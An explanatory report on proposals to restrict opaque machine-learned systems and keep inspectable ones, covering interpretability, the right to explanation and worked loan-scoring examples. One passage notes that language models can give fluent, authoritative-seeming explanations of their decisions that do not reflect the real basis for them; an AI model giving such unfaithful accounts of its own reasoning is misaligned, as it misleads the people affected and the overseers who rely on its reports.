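# Should societies restrict opaque machine-learned systems and keep inspectable computation?

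## What the proposal is and who has made it

Proposals to restrict opaque computer systems would limit software whose workings nobody can read and leave alone software whose rules a person can check. The recent versions date from 2017 onwards, after courts, hospitals and school districts had begun to use programs that learn their behaviour from data. They range from a worldwide ban on a whole line of research to a purchasing rule for public agencies. Their objections also differ. Some of the best-known versions object to the power of AI rather than its opacity, and would allow a good deal of unreadable software.

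### How hand-written and learned systems work

A traditional computer program is a list of instructions that a person wrote. For example, a programmer at a bank might write software that refuses a loan application if the applicant missed more than two payments in the past year, or if repayments would take more than 35 percent of monthly income, and otherwise sends the file to a loan officer. An applicant with one missed payment and repayments at 40 percent of income would be refused, and anyone with the program and the applicant's figures could find the line responsible. This is a *hand-written system*, or rule-based system, because people wrote its decision rules. Real ones can run to millions of lines and be very confusing.

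A *learned system* gets its behaviour from data. The bank would collect records of past loans, and the programmer would write a formula with adjustable numbers and a procedure for adjusting them, but no rule about missed payments. Suppose a very simple formula sets the risk of default equal to *w* times the number of missed payments, with *w* starting at 0.1. The first record is of a borrower who missed three payments and then defaulted, so the formula gives a risk of 0.3 when the right answer was 1. The training procedure squares the gap (0.7² = 0.49) and uses calculus to find the slope of the squared error, 2 × (0.3 − 1) × 3 = −4.2. The slope is negative, so raising *w* reduces the error. If the procedure raises *w* by one hundredth of the slope's size, *w* becomes 0.142, the same borrower's risk rises to about 0.43, and the squared error drops to 0.33. The procedure then repeats this with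 the next record, and after many passes through the data *w* settles near the value that fits the records best, without anyone having chosen it.

A model this small is still readable, since "each missed payment adds so much risk" is a rule even though a procedure found it. Learning from data does not by itself make a system unreadable. Some researchers build *interpretable models*, such as short rule lists or points scores, which they fit to data but keep simple enough to check.

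Learned systems become hard to inspect with neural networks, which underlie almost all prominent AI today. A network consists of small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own fitted numbers, or weights, adds up the results, typically replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the total to the next layer. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights. Because each later layer works on mixtures produced by the one before, a loan officer looking a few layers in may find no weight that corresponds to anything they recognise. A single weight can affect the answer for nearly every applicant, and its effect depends on all the other weights. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that modern networks have billions or trillions of weights, and that engineers are not much better at understanding them than at finding thoughts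 by looking inside a brain.

An *opaque system*, or black box, is one whose route from input to output even an expert with full access cannot follow. An engineer with that access can print every weight and, in principle, do the arithmetic by hand. But a simple network with a billion weights needs roughly two billion multiplications and additions for one pass from input to output. At one every five seconds, without sleep, a person would need more than three centuries to finish, and would then have the computer's answer but no rule that explains it. *Secrecy* is a different obstacle. A company can withhold even a simple formula, and a court can order the company to hand it over. People use "black box" for both in public debate, and at least one of the proposals below depends on which is meant.

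### What a rule would have to settle

In this report, *the boundary* means any rule that limits opaque learned systems and leaves inspectable ones free. Anyone drafting such a rule must specify which systems and uses it covers. It could cover every large neural network, only networks above a certain capability, or only those that have a readable substitute. It could apply to all uses, including research and entertainment, or only to high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income or safety.

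The proposal's effects also depend heavily on who adopts it. A state can legislate, a city can bind its own agencies, a profession can write the limit into its standards of practice, and a congregation can ask its members to do without opaque systems. A congregation that gives up every chatbot imposes little on anyone outside it, whereas the same rule from a national legislature would shut down an industry.

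### The main versions, from strongest to weakest

The most sweeping version of the proposal takes its name from the Butlerian Jihad, a war against "thinking machines" fought thousands of years before the events of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). The name alludes to Samuel Butler, who wrote the satire *Erewhon*. Plough's *Maniacal Visions* recounts that a religious commandment from that war, against any machine "in the likeness of a human mind", still shapes the politics and technology of Herbert's world. Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, quotes the scene in which an old woman explains that people handed their thinking to machines in the hope of freedom, and that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". She objects to people's dependence on machines and the power it gave others, and Herbert's characters do not complain that the machines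 were hard to understand.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took up the name in *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, published in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, on 30 June 2021. He wants a ban on research into "strong AI", meaning AI general enough to reason, think and act in the world as a human agent does. He spends much of the essay criticizing the usual case for such a ban, which rests on multiplying a small probability of catastrophe by an enormous loss. The podcaster Rob Reid, for example, reckoned that even 99.999 percent confidence in a safe outcome is equivalent to 75,000 certain deaths. Hoel answers that an enthusiast can weigh equally speculative gains against the losses, such as an end to poverty or a lower risk of nuclear war, so the calculation never ends.

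Hoel relies on the moral axiom that strong AI would be an abomination whose mere existence would debase human beings. He compares it to human–animal hybrids, which scientists could make but which, he says, the international community rejects. In his view, developing strong AI would also produce a series of failed minds that researchers would have to kill or rewrite.

Under Hoel's rule, a developer would have to show that a system is specialised in some fundamental way, that it cannot pass certain general tests, and that it is not conscious as humans are. The ban would not cover self-driving cars. It would not have covered GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2021, though Hoel thought such systems might be getting close. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot in 2026 would struggle to show that it is specialised. The rule does not depend on opacity, so it would allow an unreadable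 neural network that steers a car but forbid a human-like mind even if its code were written line by line and easy to read. An early reply, *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*, objected to the consciousness requirement on the grounds that nobody knows how to establish when an AI is conscious. Hoel admits this but treats it as a reason to abstain.

The slogan has since spread further than the essay. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after a Molotov cocktail attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man's username on Discord was "Butlerian Jihadist". *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (McBryde and Syndekit, 2026) treats the episode as the moment the phrase became part of political vocabulary. The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI, whose online forums the man had participated in, distanced themselves from the attack. Hoel's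 own model, the prohibition on hybrids, does not require violence.

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would permit far more. He wants governments to "close the Gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as combining autonomy, generality, and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. His plan of March 2025 includes hard caps on computation, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for everything that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm without proof of fault. They could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. Licences would become more demanding as capability rises. States would decide, and Aguirre thinks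 that for superintelligence at least the United States and China must agree. He expects enforcement to be feasible because very few firms make the specialised chips.

Opacity matters to Aguirre's reasoning. "How can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" he asks of superhuman systems. But he would cap computation, as a stand-in for power, rather than ban opaque systems. He counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built on neural networks, as acceptable "Tool AI" because it is capable but narrow. He considers narrow AI similar to conventional software in its range. A chess program may make moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. For more general work he favours composites of AI components and traditional software that people can monitor, and he accepts that some components may be black boxes as long as none comes close to AGI. Such composites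 may take more engineering than one giant network, but Aguirre hopes the cap will encourage transparency by removing the giant network as a competitor, which would make the more transparent design the practical one too.

The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, made a narrower demand in October 2017, which covered public agencies but not private firms' own use of AI. The first of ten recommendations in its *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) was that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, "should no longer use 'black box' AI and algorithmic systems". This includes pre-trained models that nobody has reviewed or validated, systems licensed from vendors, and processes that agencies build themselves. In *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*,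 the institute cited due process, recent studies that had found evidence of bias, and a successful lawsuit by Texas teachers whose school district had evaluated them with a black-box algorithm. It also pointed to a bill on the transparency and testing of automated decision systems that New York's City Council was then considering.

The recommendation is aimed at systems closed to scrutiny, whether through secrecy or complexity, so it only partly draws a boundary at opacity. Campolo and colleagues use "AI" for everything from early rule-based systems to deep neural networks, and they add that "at a minimum" the systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review. In AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*, Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the institute, said that citizens should be able to know how a system operates and how it was tested, and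 that an agency can sometimes disclose this without disclosing the code. On that reading, the recommendation forbids a simple hand-written formula that a vendor keeps secret but might allow a neural network that outsiders have tested thoroughly. An agency that took the recommendation's opening words literally would have to give up its neural networks, while one that met only the stated minimum could keep them.

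The mildest of the four proposals comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 against using a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. Hers is the only one that uses opacity itself as the criterion, and the only one that allows an opaque system whenever it performs better.

### The arguments on each side

The case for restricting opaque systems while keeping inspectable ones rests on three claims. The first is that a person seriously harmed by a decision has a right to the reasons for it, which an institution cannot give if it cannot read its own system. The second is that engineers who cannot read a system cannot show that it will behave safely in situations they have not tested. The third is that a community loses control over its own affairs when it depends on tools none of its members understands. The computer scientist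 Joseph Weizenbaum raised this last worry in the 1970s about large conventional programs.

Critics answer that the line is arbitrary, because human judgement is opaque too and some hand-written software is too complex for anyone to understand. They doubt that a restriction would last, since anyone who ignored it could gain an advantage over those who complied. They also call it impractical, because society would lose tools that work. The Next Web's *How to stop fearing black box AI and love the robot-ruled future* (2017) made this last objection within weeks of the AI Now report, arguing that anyone who wants a total moratorium on black-box AI is also asking cancer researchers to stop. Yet the same article endorsed AI Now's limit for government functions that require accountability, giving the example of someone sentenced to twenty years in prison for a first misdemeanour because of a computer's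 output that nobody could explain. The objection about losing useful tools is therefore much stronger against a general ban than against a rule for courts and welfare offices.

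## What makes a computation inspectable

A system is *inspectable* if a competent outsider with access to it can read its rules, follow them by hand for a single case, and check them against what the system should do. The definition applies whether a person wrote the rules or a training procedure produced them.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete learned model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release from jail. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found the model in records from Broward County, Florida, though it looks like a rule of thumb that a probation officer might have come up with.

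The list is short because CORELS counts length as a cost. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the amount of error worth accepting to save one rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Checking every possible list could take longer than anyone has, so the algorithm uses theorems to discard most of them unexamined, and it finished the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods that add rules one at a time, Rudin says, might use 200 conditions where five would do.

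COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. According to Rudin, experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company that owns it disclosed the formula. Because the company keeps the formula secret, defendants cannot read COMPAS, although they can read the learned model.

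### Five classes of government system

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort the systems that governments use into five classes, according to what each allows officials and citizens to do:

- *Hand-coded* systems run on rules that people wrote. Examples are the platforms that decide eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California.
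- *Glass-box* systems take their rules from data, but experts can still inspect the result. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a weighted sum of facts about them, and auditors can read the weights.
- *Black-box* systems have learned logic that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener of this type after it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports. No single rule contained the bias.
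- *General-purpose* systems are black boxes that a developer trains on a broad task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and that others then adapt. New York City's chatbot for business owners was one, and it wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.
- *Agentic* systems pursue goals over many steps and act on their surroundings. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot and is acquiring a language model that will query government databases for citizens.

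The restriction would separate glass-box systems from black-box ones. Rystrøm and colleagues place the two classes on a spectrum of complexity, so a legislator would have to choose the point where the restriction begins.

The typology separates readable learned systems from unreadable ones but puts all hand-written systems in one class. According to its own text, hand-written systems also vary in readability, because thousands of intersecting rules "can still exceed human cognitive limits". Even a rule that everyone can read may have unexpected effects. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that denies benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. To detect this discrimination, an inspector needs data on who was refused as well as the text of the rule.

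The two distinctions therefore give four boxes, and real or realistic systems fill all of them.

| | A competent reader with access can follow it | Even an expert with access cannot follow it |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the rules | A bank's short list of lending rules; COMPAS, if its owner disclosed it | A benefits program with thousands of interacting rules, taken as a whole |
| Training fitted the behaviour | The three-rule list from Florida; Allegheny County's risk score | A large neural network |

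Researchers often mix up different types of system. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 31 percent used one type of system to motivate the work and then studied another, while 41 percent drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Anyone arguing about where to draw the line between inspectable and opaque systems can make the same mistake, for example by citing the failure of a rule-based benefits system as evidence against neural networks.

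### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: the owner may keep the system secret, the people looking at it may lack the expertise to read it, or the computation may be so large and complex that even experts with full access can't understand it.

Secrecy does harm. The COMPAS score ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Anyone with the formula could see it at once. But neither secrecy nor a defendant's inability to read code is a reason to forbid a type of computation. A disclosure order ends the secrecy, and the defendant can hire someone who reads code, much as litigants hire accountants.

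Unlike secrecy or a reader's lack of training, scale and complexity remain after a system is disclosed to experts. A workable boundary should therefore depend on whether a competent reader with full access can follow the computation. Societies would still need a disclosure rule, because a readable formula doesn't help the person it is applied to if a company keeps it secret.

### What the reader has to be able to do

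The word "follow" also needs a definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. The later magazine version distinguishes three senses of transparency.

The strictest standard is *simulatability*, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that produces the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. He also points out that following one prediction can be much easier than understanding the whole model. A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, might have a million end points but need only twenty yes-or-no questions to reach any one of them.

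*Decomposability* requires every input, number and step to have a meaning someone can put into words, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs fail this test. A model that passes can still mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

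*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, a mathematician can prove that training will reach a single solution. Lipton noted that modern deep learning had no such guarantee.

The boundary requires the first two senses, at least for individual cases, but not the third. A judge can assess the Florida rules without knowing how CORELS found them, and a well-understood training method can produce a linear model with 50,000 inputs that nobody can make sense of. Requiring a reader to grasp the whole system at once would be too strict, because hardly any useful program would pass.

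The last part of the definition of an inspectable system is that a reader can check it against what it should do. None of Lipton's three senses covers this check, which also requires a law, a policy or a specification to compare the system with.

### A worked example

A hypothetical bank has two systems for judging loan applications. Both use the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year, the share of monthly income that repayments would take, and years in the current job. An applicant has missed one payment, would spend 40 percent of her income on repayments, and has been in her job for one year.

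The first system is a list of three rules:

1. If the applicant missed more than two payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if repayments would exceed 35 percent of income and the applicant has been in the job for less than two years, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Rule 1 does not apply to her, because she missed only one payment. Rule 2 does, because 40 is more than 35 and one year is less than two, so the bank refuses the loan. She can see that she would qualify after another year in the job, or if she borrowed less. She can also argue that the rule is bad.

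The second system is a neural network with two units, A and B. Let *m* be the number of missed payments (1), *r* the repayments in tenths of income (4), and *y* the years in the job (1). Each unit replaces a negative total with zero. The bank refuses the loan if the final score is above 1.

A = 0.5*m* + 0.4*r* − 0.3*y* = 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.8

B = −0.6*m* + 0.2*r* + 0.5*y* = −0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7

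Score = A − 0.5B = 1.8 − 0.35 = 1.45

The bank refuses again. Neither unit stands for anything a banker would recognise, but a little algebra makes the network readable. As long as both units are above zero, substituting the first two lines into the third gives

score = 0.8*m* + 0.3*r* − 0.55*y*.

If B is zero, the score is A, or 0.5*m* + 0.4*r* − 0.3*y*. If A is zero, the score is at most zero, so the bank always approves. That is the whole network, so an inspector can see that a missed payment adds 0.8 to the score in one situation and 0.5 in another, and can check whether the bank's policy allows that. Lipton wrote more generally that long rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than compact neural networks.

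Now suppose the network has a billion weights, arranged in a thousand layers of 1,000 units, with each unit taking input from every unit in the layer before. The algebra above was short because two units, each either at zero or above it, allow at most four combinations. This network's million units allow up to 2^1,000,000, a number with about 300,000 digits. Many of these combinations can never occur, but nobody could list the ones that do, and each can have its own formula.

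An engineer could still work out the formula for one applicant with a computer's help, but it might no longer hold if the applicant's circumstances changed slightly.

A larger network also takes longer to work through. At five seconds per operation, the small network's 12 multiplications, additions and subtractions take one minute. A network with a billion weights would take three centuries, more than a hundred million times as long, which no one could reasonably call a "reasonable time". Researchers have identified what some parts of large networks compute, but they cannot yet turn a whole network into rules that an inspector could follow.

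### Five test cases

Proposals for separating inspectable from opaque computation tend to sound alike until someone applies them to systems that are hard to classify. The sections that follow use five such systems as tests.

1. *A secret points formula.* It adds up points for facts such as age and past offences, and its owner will not disclose it. COMPAS, on Rudin's account, is close to this. Disclosure would make it inspectable.
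2. *A short rule list learned from data.* The Florida list is an example. Anyone can read it, so a ban on "machine learning" would remove it for no good reason.
3. *A benefits program with thousands of interacting hand-written rules.* An official can usually trace why one claimant lost a payment, but may be unable to predict everything that would follow from changing a rule.
4. *A large network frozen after training.* Its weights no longer change, so an agency can test the same version repeatedly and, if it also fixes any random choices, reproduce a result exactly. The weights are no easier to read.
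5. *A long program written by a language model.* It consists of ordinary code, which a programmer can read line by line, but no person chose its rules and possibly no person has read all of them.

Three of these are fairly easy to classify under the definition of an inspectable system. The points formula and the short list are inspectable once the reader has access, and the frozen network is not.

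The benefits program is harder to classify. Someone can inspect a single decision by following the claimant's case and comparing each step with the statute, but checking the whole program may be beyond anyone. The program could be allowed under a rule meant to protect individual claimants, but a rule meant to ensure that officials understand their own policy might have to require a simpler program.

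A program written by a language model is neither learned nor hand-written in the usual sense, so a restriction on opaque systems would have to specify whether it applies to the finished code or to the model that wrote it. If it applies to the code, the program has to meet the same standard as one a person wrote.

### Whether opacity is a choice

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no technology makes a system impossible to understand. Someone built the system for a purpose, and someone decided it was good enough to use. Those people must have had goals, alternatives they turned down, and reasons to believe the system would work, and an overseer can demand to know all of these. Kroll calls understanding a system through its design *intensional* understanding. He adds *extensional* understanding, which comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs, and effects on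 people.

On this view, when outsiders can get neither, the cause is the power of whoever runs the system. Complexity is no excuse, since aviation systems are complex and still come with strong safety guarantees. An organisation that applies a learning method to whatever data it has, without considering what the result should capture, has chosen not to understand its own system. Kroll calls the use of such inadequate technology malpractice.

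Much of this holds for large networks. New York chose to use a language model to answer employers' legal questions, and Rystrøm and colleagues say the city launched it without sufficient testing on that task. If an overseer had asked for evidence that the model was fit for that purpose, as Kroll recommends, the inadequate testing would have been obvious.

Kroll's argument is weaker on how much the designers know. When designers write a system by hand, they write its decision rules, so the record of the design includes them. For a large network, they choose the data, the layout of the units and the goal of training, and the training procedure then sets the weights. Even a perfect record of their decisions would not contain the rule the network used to turn down a particular applicant. He concedes that learned systems are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, and that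 audits can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's full workings.

In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model might learn that well-dressed people tend to have higher incomes, and he wants reviewers to reject a model that relies on clothing. If the inputs are columns in a table, a reviewer can look for one about clothes and delete it. But if a large network works from video interviews, the reviewer has to suspect that clothing matters and then run experiments to check, so reviewers who never think of clothing will probably miss it.

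Kroll objects to critics who conclude that the only answer is to keep opaque systems out of important decisions. Yet his main claim is compatible with keeping them out, because if opacity is a choice, a legislature can forbid public agencies to make it. Kroll and supporters of the boundary actually disagree about whether good design records and thorough testing provide enough assurance when nobody can read the rules.

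### Why an after-the-fact explanation is not inspection

Another way to avoid the boundary is to keep the opaque system and add an *after-the-fact explanation*. This is a simpler account of an output, and it may not match how the system produced that output.

Suppose the bank in the example uses its two-unit network but gives the applicant the three-rule list as an explanation. The list gives the right verdict and a sensible reason. She borrows less, so that repayments would take 30 percent of her income, and applies again. She would now qualify under the list, but in the network A is 1.4, B is 0.5 and the score is 1.15, so the bank refuses her again. She needed to get down to 25 percent. She could have worked this out from the formula 0.8*m* + 0.3*r* − 0.55*y*, because it is the network's own calculation in a shorter form.

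Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched a bank's model everywhere, the bank could use the explanation instead, which would mean that the model was interpretable all along. When an explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, the person who receives it cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10 percent.

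An explanation can predict a system's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, included race in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the approximation could rely on race even if COMPAS used only those two. ProPublica also compared scores with later arrests and found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Rudin's objection does not affect this second finding, which Kroll cites, because the comparison requires no theory about how COMPAS works.

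Saliency maps, a common form of explanation for images, highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other the label "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them. Lipton adds that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, concluded that most explanation methods then available were at best "locally reliable but globally misleading".

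Language models can produce fluent explanations of their decisions, which makes their opacity harder to notice. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these explanations can seem authoritative even when they don't reflect the real basis of the decision.

After-the-fact explanations can still help find faults. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She thinks even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed this. Such an explanation can be useful to an engineer even if it is unreliable, because she can check it by altering the image and running the network again. Someone who receives the same sort of explanation in a refusal letter usually can't test it.

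## The argument that people are owed reasons for decisions

A bank that gives a misleading explanation in a refusal letter wrongs the applicant only if it owed her a true one. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating schoolteachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and its formula proprietary, and the teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they or their colleagues had been fired. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, asked how officials could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

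Her question contains an argument for the boundary:

1. An institution that exercises serious power over people owes them reasons for its decisions, in a form they can check and contest.
2. An institution that decides by means of an opaque system cannot supply such reasons.
3. An institution that cannot supply the reasons it owes should not exercise its power in that way, even if its decisions are otherwise good.
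4. Therefore institutions should not use opaque systems to exercise serious power over people.

People who make the argument often leave out the third step. Without it, a welfare office could admit that it owes claimants reasons but reply that accuracy matters more. IMPACT is an imperfect example because its formula was secret as well as complex, so disclosing the formula might have been enough.

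### Who owes reasons to whom

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins *The Right to Explanation* (2022) with Josef K. from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. K. cannot influence the rules, adjust his behaviour to them, or challenge a mistake. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things *informed self-advocacy*. She argues that people need it wherever they are subject to a hierarchy they cannot reasonably avoid, including courts, welfare offices, and some private firms.

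Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. It has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. The last condition is difficult to meet because writing a personal account of every decision would take up nearly all of an office's time. She therefore asks only for an outline of the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and some information about what people can do to meet them. She also proposes free experts to help people use this information. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them what was wrong, such as a missing signature.

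Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works, which social media companies do as well as states. He thinks those who govern must meet a *publicity requirement*, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the power over them is legitimate and properly authorised.

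Lazar illustrates the requirement with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. Neither you nor anyone watching can establish that she is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, because authority partly consists in people being able to recognise it.

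John Danaher's concern in *The Threat of Algocracy* is people's part in government. An *algocracy* is a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what the people inside the system can do. Officials may still be formally in charge. For example, a tax office's software could choose whom to audit and leave an official to approve each audit, but an official who cannot follow the selection would struggle to challenge it. Danaher separates this worry from the more familiar privacy worry about the covert collection of personal data.

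Danaher thinks the legitimacy of a public procedure depends on both its results and how it treats people, including whether they can understand it and contribute to it, and that these can conflict. He adapts an argument about rule by experts from the political philosopher David Estlund, who presents it as a threat to democracy. If political decisions can have better and worse outcomes, and some people are better at finding the good ones, it seems those people should decide. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that finds good outcomes more reliably than people do should be given authority, even if nobody can understand it.

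A welfare office could meet Lazar's requirements without meeting Vredenburgh's. An elected committee might examine the office's software in private and report only that it follows the law. Lazar allows institutions to explain themselves to representatives when wider disclosure would defeat the purpose, for example when an army uses AI against an enemy or when applicants could game the system. But a claimant who lost her payment would still not know what to change or what to appeal. Lazar, in turn, would object to an office where nobody could find out who had authorised a software contractor to adapt the law, even if every claimant got a correct and helpful letter.

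Danaher disagrees with both about the remedy. He argues that resisting algorithmic government would be morally undesirable, and that attempts to accommodate it are unlikely to preserve human participation and understanding. He therefore gives a reason for the boundary but does not think a boundary would be a good answer. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to him, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only through the resulting violations of people's rights and of duties towards them. If this is correct, supporters of the boundary have to show what those violations are and cannot rely on incomprehension alone.

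### Which decisions need reasons

People don't owe reasons for everything they do. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) says he would demand an explanation from his daughter if she hit her brother, but not if she suddenly started to dance. The need for an explanation comes from the act and the harm it can do, so it would be silly to conclude that children must be "explicable". Robbins thinks companies and ethicists make a similar mistake when they declare that AI must be explicable.

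Someone playing Go against a program is not owed reasons for its moves. Robbins says the same of software that flags suspicious credit card payments, since the customer makes the final decision by confirming the purchase. He also describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and detected the attacks 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot cause harm, because an attack it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. But an operator who comes to rely on the program may listen less carefully, and Robbins concedes that it is very hard to establish that a system carries no risk. The example still shows how much people could lose under a rule against all opaque systems.

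Vredenburgh argues that the right does not apply when little is at stake. When the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. She accepts vaguer explanations for benefits such as jobs, partly because a single employer's refusal usually matters less than a prison sentence and partly because fair competition requires only that applicants be equally well informed.

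Judging each decision by its own stakes would miss some uses of power. Lazar points out that a social media platform's choice to promote or demote one person's post may matter little, while the same choice made across millions of posts can shape a country's public debate. A legislator who agreed with him would have to consider the whole system of decisions as well as a typical decision.

Robbins mainly objects to using learned systems when reasons do matter. An explanation is useful only if someone can judge whether the considerations in it are acceptable. If a bank's program refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, a loan officer has to know whether that ratio is a good ground for refusal. But if the bank already knows which considerations should count, Robbins says, it can write them into an ordinary program. It needs machine learning only when it doesn't know them,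 and then it can't evaluate the explanation. He concludes that no decision requiring an explanation should be left to machine learning, and that institutions should automate such decisions only with hard-coded rules.

This conclusion goes further than the argument allows. A bank can know that it may consider missed payments but not race, without knowing how much weight a missed payment deserves. Past loans are good evidence about that weight. People can also recognise a bad reason when they see one, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. Robbins's argument works against a large network whose considerations are learned from thousands of inputs. It has much less force against a points score whose designers chose five permitted facts and used data to set the points, because an official can read the result and reject it. The argument therefore supports requiring systems to be inspectable,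 which would allow some learned systems as well as hand-written ones.

The argument that people are owed reasons also supports drawing the boundary by type of decision. A legislature can forbid opaque systems for decisions that need reasons, such as sentencing or the withdrawal of benefits, without restricting the Go program. The French and EU rulings on self-learning systems also concern particular official uses. Robbins notes that such a principle is no longer about AI. It would apply equally to a human official who refused to explain her decision.

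### The rule and the mechanism that applies it

Suppose a library charges 20 pence a day for overdue books and bills a borrower £3. If she knows the rule and the two dates, she can check that the book was 15 days late without reading the library's software. Reasons for a decision are different from a description of the machinery that produced it, and people usually want the reasons. Robbins makes a similar point about AlphaGo. Its developers published a detailed account of how it selects a move, but the account does not mention any feature that made a particular move good.

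The second premise is therefore false if it means that nobody can give reasons without understanding the mechanism. Vredenburgh asks for knowledge of the high-level rules that connect inputs to outputs, but that knowledge need not include the code or the details of a particular run. For a neural network, she would accept an after-the-fact explanation from a simpler model with explicit rules, if engineers have tested that model's outputs against the network's.

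But the library had a rule before it had any software, whereas a bank that uses a large neural network may never have adopted anything more precise than "lend to people who are likely to repay". The simpler model is then only an approximation of the network that someone made later. The borrower in the previous section was given an explanation of this kind, followed its three rules, and was refused again. Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful, because people change their behaviour and do no better.

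Her example of a successful outline explanation is Australia's automated system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, known as Robodebt. It spread people's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they were out of work and entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debts without learning anything more about their own files. But Robodebt applied a hand-written rule, so the published method was the one the system used. The example doesn't show that an approximation of a neural network would help people as much.

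Legal theorists have long been concerned that institutions may not apply the rules they state. Greenstein (2021), in *Preserving the rule of law in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, recounts eight principles that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out in 1964, including that rules must be published and intelligible, and that officials must apply them as declared. An agency that publishes a clear policy and decides cases with a large network may meet the first two requirements, but neither the agency nor a claimant can establish by reading the network that the policy is applied as declared.

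Lazar says explicitly that publicity does not require technical explanations of how inscrutable models work. Without reading the model's weights, an agency can show which rules it meant to apply, what data it trained the model on, who chose the model, and who gave those people authority. It can also change one fact in an applicant's file, such as race, to see whether the result changes, and check whether trivial changes to the input reverse the decision.

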